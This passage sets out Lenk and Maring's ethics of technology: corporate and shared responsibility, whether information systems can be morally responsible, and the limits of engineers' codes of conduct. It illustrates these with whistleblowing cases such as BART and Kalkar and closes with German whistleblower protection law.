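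Another option is joint liability, which makes every relevant firm in a region liable for the whole damage. A victim can sue any of them, and the firms divide the cost among themselves. But this can create a new trap, because a firm that pays for clean equipment may still have to pay for damage caused by its neighbours' pollution. Lenk therefore wanted premiums and incentives that match the hazard each firm creates. His general guideline was as many laws and prohibitions as necessary and as much incentive and individual initiative as possible, which he admitted might sound "rather global and vague".

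Lenk held nobody morally responsible for unforeseeable damage. Strict liability, which requires payment without proof of fault, can still compensate the victims, but paying under it is not an admission of guilt.

### Firms, members and degrees of responsibility

Lenk and Maring first hold a firm itself responsible, then ask which of its members share that responsibility. They require a separate justification for holding each person responsible. Their best example for separating the firm's responsibility from its members', from 1996, is the American company Manville. In the 1930s it produced asbestos although it knew that the material was making its workers ill, and it did not tell them. By the time the victims could sue, the board had long since changed. The new directors had done nothing wrong, yet it seems odd to conclude that nobody owed the victims anything. Lenk and Maring thought the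 company was still morally responsible. Manville eventually had to stay in business and use its profits to compensate surviving victims and the families of the dead.

In Lenk and Maring's account, a firm can be held responsible without being a person with a mind. It acts only through the people in it, but its actions have real effects, and the purpose of holding it responsible is to change its behaviour. Where the law fails, public shame may work. They mentioned the consumer boycott that kept an oil company from sinking the Brent Spar platform in the Atlantic in 1995.

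Lenk studied how a person's co-responsibility grows with power and knowledge by looking at their "strategic centrality", meaning how far they can influence or disrupt the system they work in. Someone with no possible influence bears no responsibility, but the person at the top does not bear all of it. Lenk and Earl MacCormac, a former science adviser to the state of North Carolina, set out to model such positions, partly with a method by Thomas Saaty that distinguishes levels of power in public decisions.

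The obvious objection is that this can show that a plant manager bears more responsibility than a technician, but not how much more. A regulator who has to cut a region's emissions by a thousand tonnes needs to know how much each firm must contribute. Lenk and Maring replied with their argument against the pie model, which is that compensation can be divided but moral responsibility cannot. If it could, a large enough committee would be responsible for nothing.

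The reply is convincing about blame, since all the wine-growers cheated and none of them cheated less because there were many of them. It is less convincing about what people must do next, where amounts matter. Lenk also wavers, writing that everyone in a system is "co-responsible in proportion to their practical influence", though he rejects proportions elsewhere. He conceded that much work remained in combining degrees of influence with a responsibility that does not shrink as numbers grow. In the meantime, Lenk and Maring suggested precautions against irresponsible committees, such as consulting outside experts and appointing somebody to argue the opposing case.

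### Can an information system be responsible?

Lenk and Maring wrote in 2002 that information systems cannot be morally responsible, citing a 1989 article by Lenk on the question. In their view, engineers should make computers more reliable, but computers are not moral beings, and people cannot hand over their own accountability to them. The computer scientist Klaus Haefner, by contrast, had written in 1984 that responsibilities now lie in systems because the individual is overtaxed. Lenk also feared that people would excuse themselves by claiming that "the system did it".

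Lenk and Maring admitted that this thesis "must still be elaborated", and their view of corporations shows why. In 1996 they had argued that a corporation can bear moral responsibility without being a metaphysical person, and that such responsibility does not depend simply on physical or biological properties. If so, computers can't be excluded from moral responsibility merely because they aren't moral beings. A better argument would be that a corporation consists of people who can feel shame, fear a boycott and change course, while blaming an information system puts no pressure on anyone. Lenk and Maring provided the elements of this argument but did not make it themselves.

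## What can professional codes of conduct achieve?

A profession can put pressure on its members, usually through a code of conduct, whereas blame puts no pressure on a machine. In their project report from around 1992, Lenk and Maring recommended a code for computer experts to help stop responsibility from disappearing into information systems. Lenk's closing chapter in *Technikverantwortung* deals with codes of ethics more generally. The main argument is in the project report and the 2002 paper, which both list that chapter in their references. Lenk added most of the cases in 2009.

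### A survey of 280 codes

For their project, Lenk and Maring recorded about 280 codes of ethics and similar texts, such as oaths for scientists or engineers, and obtained the wording of two-thirds of them. Most came from American professional organisations, especially associations of engineers and scientists. The associations shared largely the same fundamental principles and differed mostly in their specific guidelines, which regulate matters such as how a member may advertise.

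A collection of texts can show what associations ask of their members, but not whether the members comply. A mostly American sample is also weak evidence about Germany, which Lenk and Maring thought lagged behind other industrial countries in developing codes.

The codes changed over time. In his essay in Maring's collection, Lenk wrote that most codes since 1947 have made the safety, health and welfare of the public central. He compared the American civil engineers' code of 1914 with the 1984 code of the American Association of Engineering Societies. Both describe the engineer as a loyal agent or trustee of the employer or client. But older codes forbade engineers to criticise one another's work, while the 1984 code allowed fair criticism. It also required engineers who noticed a danger to the public to inform their employer or client formally and, if necessary, consider disclosing it further.

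Lenk concluded that the profession now permitted and even demanded whistleblowing (raising the alarm about dangerous or unethical conduct in one's own organisation). His conclusion goes a little too far, since an engineer can consider disclosure and decide against it.

### Ethos and ethics

Lenk and Maring found that most codes recorded the ethos of a particular profession, meaning its customs and standards, rather than ethics in the strict sense, which concerns universal moral norms. For example, a rule against underbidding a colleague belongs to the ethos of engineers, whereas a rule against concealing a crack in a bridge is ethical because it protects people outside the profession.

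Mixing the two affects what a code does in practice. Lenk reported in Maring's collection that many disputes before the ethics committee of the US National Society of Professional Engineers were about advertising, unfair competition and improper advantages. The committee therefore dealt mostly with how engineers treated one another, and less with what their projects did to society or the environment. One likely reason is that a competitor who loses a contract knows whom to accuse and has a motive to complain, while people living near a badly designed plant may not know that the committee exists.

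The line between ethos and ethics is not always sharp. A ban on bribes keeps competition fair among engineers, but it also protects the public from a contractor who won the job with a bribe. Since Lenk and Maring normally count following a professional code as a moral duty too, they are best understood as objecting to the balance of the typical code, which has too many rules that protect the profession and too few that protect everyone else.

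### Codes for people without a boss

Lenk and Maring also complained that the codes address engineers as if they were self-employed or top managers. Most German engineers are neither, and Lenk and Maring suspected the same was true in the United States. In his chapter in Maring's collection, Ropohl wrote that more than three quarters of engineers are employees or civil servants. A consulting engineer can decline a project they object to and look for another client, but an employee who declines is disobeying an instruction.

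Employees also have to follow company codes and management principles, which mainly set out the goals and tasks of the business. An engineer whose professional association puts the public first may therefore work under company rules that give priority to the firm's aims.

Complying with a code can be costly even for the self-employed. Suppose two consultants bid for the same contract, and only one includes the price of proper safety tests. She will probably lose it, and nobody may find out that her rival left the tests out. Lenk and Maring recognised this as a social trap, like the one in which the wine-growers filled their barrel with water. They concluded that codes alone cannot solve the problems of control, sanctions and trust.

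Lenk and Maring think codes can make engineers and their associations more aware of moral problems. This is useful but limited. Lenk pointed out in 2009 that awareness often makes a decision harder, because it is much easier to follow exact regulations than to take a personal stand.

### The remedies

Some of the remedies concern the text of the code. Lenk and Maring wanted codes to include priorities and decision criteria, so that an engineer who owes loyalty to her employer and safety to the public can tell which comes first. They also wanted guidelines more definite than "serve the public" but general enough to cover more than one case. Their own priority rules could be such guidelines, at least where people agree on the size of the risk.

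The project report also proposed separating the moral parts of a code from the internal rules of the profession. Lenk and Maring expected this to prevent misunderstandings and make the code easier to enforce. A committee could then treat a misleading advertisement and a falsified safety test as different kinds of offence.

Lenk and Maring also wanted codes to separate duties from ideals. For instance, a code could require engineers to report a serious danger to their superiors, and describe giving up their careers to stop it as an ideal. This would tell engineers the minimum they owe. But it could also give them an excuse to stop at that minimum, so the code would need to specify what they must do if their superiors ignore the report.

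The other remedies lie outside the code itself. Lenk and Maring wanted ethics committees in all research organisations whose projects directly involve people, not only in hospitals and medical research. Lenk added in 2009 that conflicts under a code call for arbitration, because the code alone cannot settle them. He did not think committees could supervise science as a whole. In 1981 he had doubted a proposal for a permanent commission to steer biomedical research, because nobody can foresee every discovery and its uses. He thought commissions worked for narrow technical tasks such as setting emission limits. Judging whether a particular warning is justified is roughly this kind of task for a committee.

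Lenk recalled in Maring's collection that in 1981 he had also proposed ombudsmen, independent people who take up complaints, especially in connection with the engineering associations. He had wanted technology firms to have people whom employees could trust with ethical problems, too, and an ombudsman for future generations. The printed version of his 1981 lecture includes the last idea, as a federal commissioner for the interests of later generations. The first kind of ombudsman would help engineers with complaints, such as the one who warned about the Berlin Congress Hall and had no neutral body to turn to, while the commissioner would have to speak for people who cannot complain.

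Codes would also have more effect if they carried legal weight. The project report suggested using general clauses whose content courts have to fill in, such as the one on "good customs" in the German Civil Code. A judge could then consult the engineers' code when deciding whether a contract violates good customs. This depends on separating ethics from ethos, since otherwise a profession's rules on fees and advertising might gain legal weight along with its rules on safety.

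Lenk and Maring also called for legal support for employees who come under pressure because of their high ethical standards. They feared that without it, codes could become mere pretences or "ineffective alibis". They recommended professional oaths as well, although in 1981 Lenk had found the idea of an academic oath rather idyllic. His earlier doubt seems right, because an oath does not protect the person who keeps it.

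Finally, engineers should learn to deal with such conflicts before they face them at work. Lenk and Maring wanted ethics to be compulsory in engineering degrees and taught through cases. American teachers could use published case collections and anonymised cases from the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE). By contrast, Lenk reported in 2009 that only two science or engineering faculties at Karlsruhe required students to take even one course outside their subject.

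### Three engineers and a train

The best test of these remedies is a case that Lenk described at length in Maring's collection. From about 1960, Bay Area Rapid Transit (BART) developed a commuter railway with automatic train control around San Francisco. Managers who knew nothing about systems analysis advertised it as the best and safest in the world. Three engineers, Hjortsvang, Blankenzee and Bruder, warned during the planning that the control system was seriously flawed and that BART was building it too cheaply.

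Their superiors dismissed the warnings as exaggerated and called the engineers troublemakers. The engineers then went to the board, and one of its members, who was also a mayor, informed the local press. BART fired all three engineers without compensation or explanation. The state engineering association and its regional branch supported them, but without success. The case attracted wide attention only when the safety system failed and a train crashed, injuring several people. A similar accident during testing, with nobody on board, had changed nothing. Later independent studies confirmed the engineers' warnings.

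The three went to court, and the IEEE supported them with a brief. But the case ended because they had concealed from management that they had prompted the mayor to intervene. They accepted a poor settlement because they needed the money. BART managers also made it harder for one of them to find work by calling him a troublemaker. Six years later, the three received the IEEE's first award for outstanding service in the public interest, with a certificate and 750 dollars each.

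Better wording in their association's code would hardly have helped the engineers, since Lenk found that they had acted properly under it. They needed protection from dismissal and a body that BART had to listen to, not a clearer ranking of safety and loyalty. The association could approve of their conduct and eventually reward it, but it could not give them their jobs back.

Lenk treated the engineers' concealment of their approach to the mayor as a formal error with no bearing on their conduct, and wrote that they had kept entirely to the official channels. This is too generous, because the concealment gave BART a reason to distrust them, even though they were right about the trains. It is also an argument for an ombudsman, since engineers with a recognised, confidential way to raise a concern have less reason to act behind their employer's back.

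Another of Lenk's cases ended better. An electrical engineer in medical research warned that a new prosthesis was dangerous, and those in charge blocked him at first. He turned to the IEEE, whose ethics board took up the case and got the design changed. The board originated with Stephen Unger, an electrical engineer who campaigned for professional ethics. One success does not show how often such a board succeeds, but it supports Lenk's view that a code needs an organisation willing to act on it.

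The IEEE also published lists of "unethical companies". Lenk considered this politically and legally questionable but thought it had worked. Such lists are a risky substitute for arbitration, however, because a false accusation can do a firm lasting damage.

### Nine replies from Germany

To find out whether such conflicts also occurred in Germany, a group of philosophers that included Lenk started a survey, led by Ropohl, in the *VDI-Nachrichten*, the newspaper of the German engineers' association. Although the paper had a circulation of 60,000 and the organisers promised anonymity, they received only nine relevant reports. According to Lenk, people took this as a sign that all was well in Germany.

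The survey does not support that conclusion. It depended on readers coming forward, so a low response could mean either that conflicts were rare or that few engineers wanted to talk about them. In Maring's collection, Ropohl argued that engineers kept quiet for fear of losing their jobs, and that many conflicts became known only when they reached the labour courts. This is plausible, but nine replies cannot prove it either.

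One of the nine was serious. An electronics specialist who worked on measuring instruments for the nuclear reactor at Kalkar came to doubt the safety equipment because he had seen problems with insulating material and changes in its shape. Management replied that other safety systems would catch any measurement errors. It also mentioned the cost of checking all the plug connections and the danger of bad publicity, and threatened to take him to court if he went public.

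He went public anyway and informed the technical inspection association. The company dismissed him without notice and threatened him with a penalty of half a million marks if he continued to call the plant unsafe. When he did not give in, it sued him and lost. The court expressly allowed him to say that the reactor was dangerous. Lenk noted that apparently nothing else changed. The project later failed for other reasons, probably economic and legal ones, and the site became an amusement park.

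The law protected this engineer's right to speak, but the judgment did not settle whether he was right about the insulation. An ethics committee with access to independent experts could have investigated that question before he lost his job. If the company's other safety systems were sufficient, the committee could have reassured him, and if not, it could have demanded that the connections be checked. But it would have needed access to the plant, which a voluntary association cannot simply demand.

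### Must an engineer be a hero?

Lenk took seriously the common objection that codes of ethics require heroism from people with families to support and mortgages to pay. He quoted a senior Ford engineer who was asked why nobody had kept pressing the company's director about the Pinto's fuel tank. The engineer replied that anyone who did would have been fired on the spot. Lenk thought the Ford engineers had in a sense failed morally by not pressing the matter, but he left open whether people can be blamed for not being heroes.

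He was more definite about the consequences for codes. If moral conduct makes martyrs of engineers, as it did at BART, nobody can rely on it becoming widespread. He therefore argued in Maring's collection that associations must embed their codes in institutional procedures, such as committees, negotiation, arbitration and sanctions. An engineer could then pass a warning to people whose job is to deal with it, instead of taking on her employer alone.

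This answers part of the objection well. A procedure makes speaking up easier, and it can also protect employers and colleagues from false alarms. But colleagues may still shun the engineer, and her employer may find another pretext for passing her over. Lenk admitted that people who keep quiet usually have a more comfortable life.

Ropohl was more pessimistic. An engineer who refuses to work on a dangerous project may keep a clear conscience, but the firm can often give the work to a less scrupulous colleague. He therefore wanted unconditional protection against dismissal for employees who refuse work or alert the public for reasons of conscience. He also thought that individuals could not bear responsibility for technology without help from firms, associations and the state. This position fits Lenk and Maring's view of corporate responsibility better than a code that addresses only individual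 engineers does.

"Unconditional" protection may go too far if it covers careless or malicious accusations. It would be sensible to require the engineer to have reasonable grounds for concern. She should not have to prove the danger, since even the BART engineers had full confirmation only afterwards.

### Germany since 2001

German associations were slow to adopt such codes. Lenk recalled that the German electrical engineers' association had once rejected a proposal simply to translate and adopt the IEEE's code. In his view, this began to change only with the VDI's *Ethical Principles of the Engineering Profession* of 2001. He welcomed their emphasis on public welfare and safety but found the wording still rather general and vague. He also cited them to support embedding codes in committees and decision procedures.

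In the preamble to its 2001 principles, the VDI promised advice, mediation and protection on questions of responsibility for technology. This came close to what Lenk had been asking for. But Ropohl reported in Maring's collection that by 2008 the association had done nothing to keep the promise. He was still calling for an ethics commission or ombudsman, awards for responsible conduct and a fund for engineers in financial difficulty. The principles therefore went beyond a professional ethos, but for at least seven years they lacked the institutions Lenk considered essential.

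Ropohl wrote that German courts had until recently refused to excuse employees who broke confidentiality for reasons of conscience, and that the first legislative initiatives to protect whistleblowers dated from 2008. A general Whistleblower Protection Act, the *Hinweisgeberschutzgesetz*, came into force in July 2023 and implemented a 2019 European Union directive. It prohibits reprisals against people who report breaches of the law within its scope, requires employers with at least 50 workers to set up an internal reporting office, and provides for external offices run by public authorities.

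The Act meets much of Lenk and Maring's demand for legal support, and the external offices give employees somewhere to turn outside the firm. These offices are not quite the ombudsmen Lenk had in mind, because they deal with breaches of the law and do not arbitrate moral disputes. The Act also protects employees who go straight to the public, but only in limited circumstances, such as an imminent danger to the public interest. An engineer who thinks a design is dangerous even though it complies with every regulation may therefore still have little more than her profession's code to rely on.
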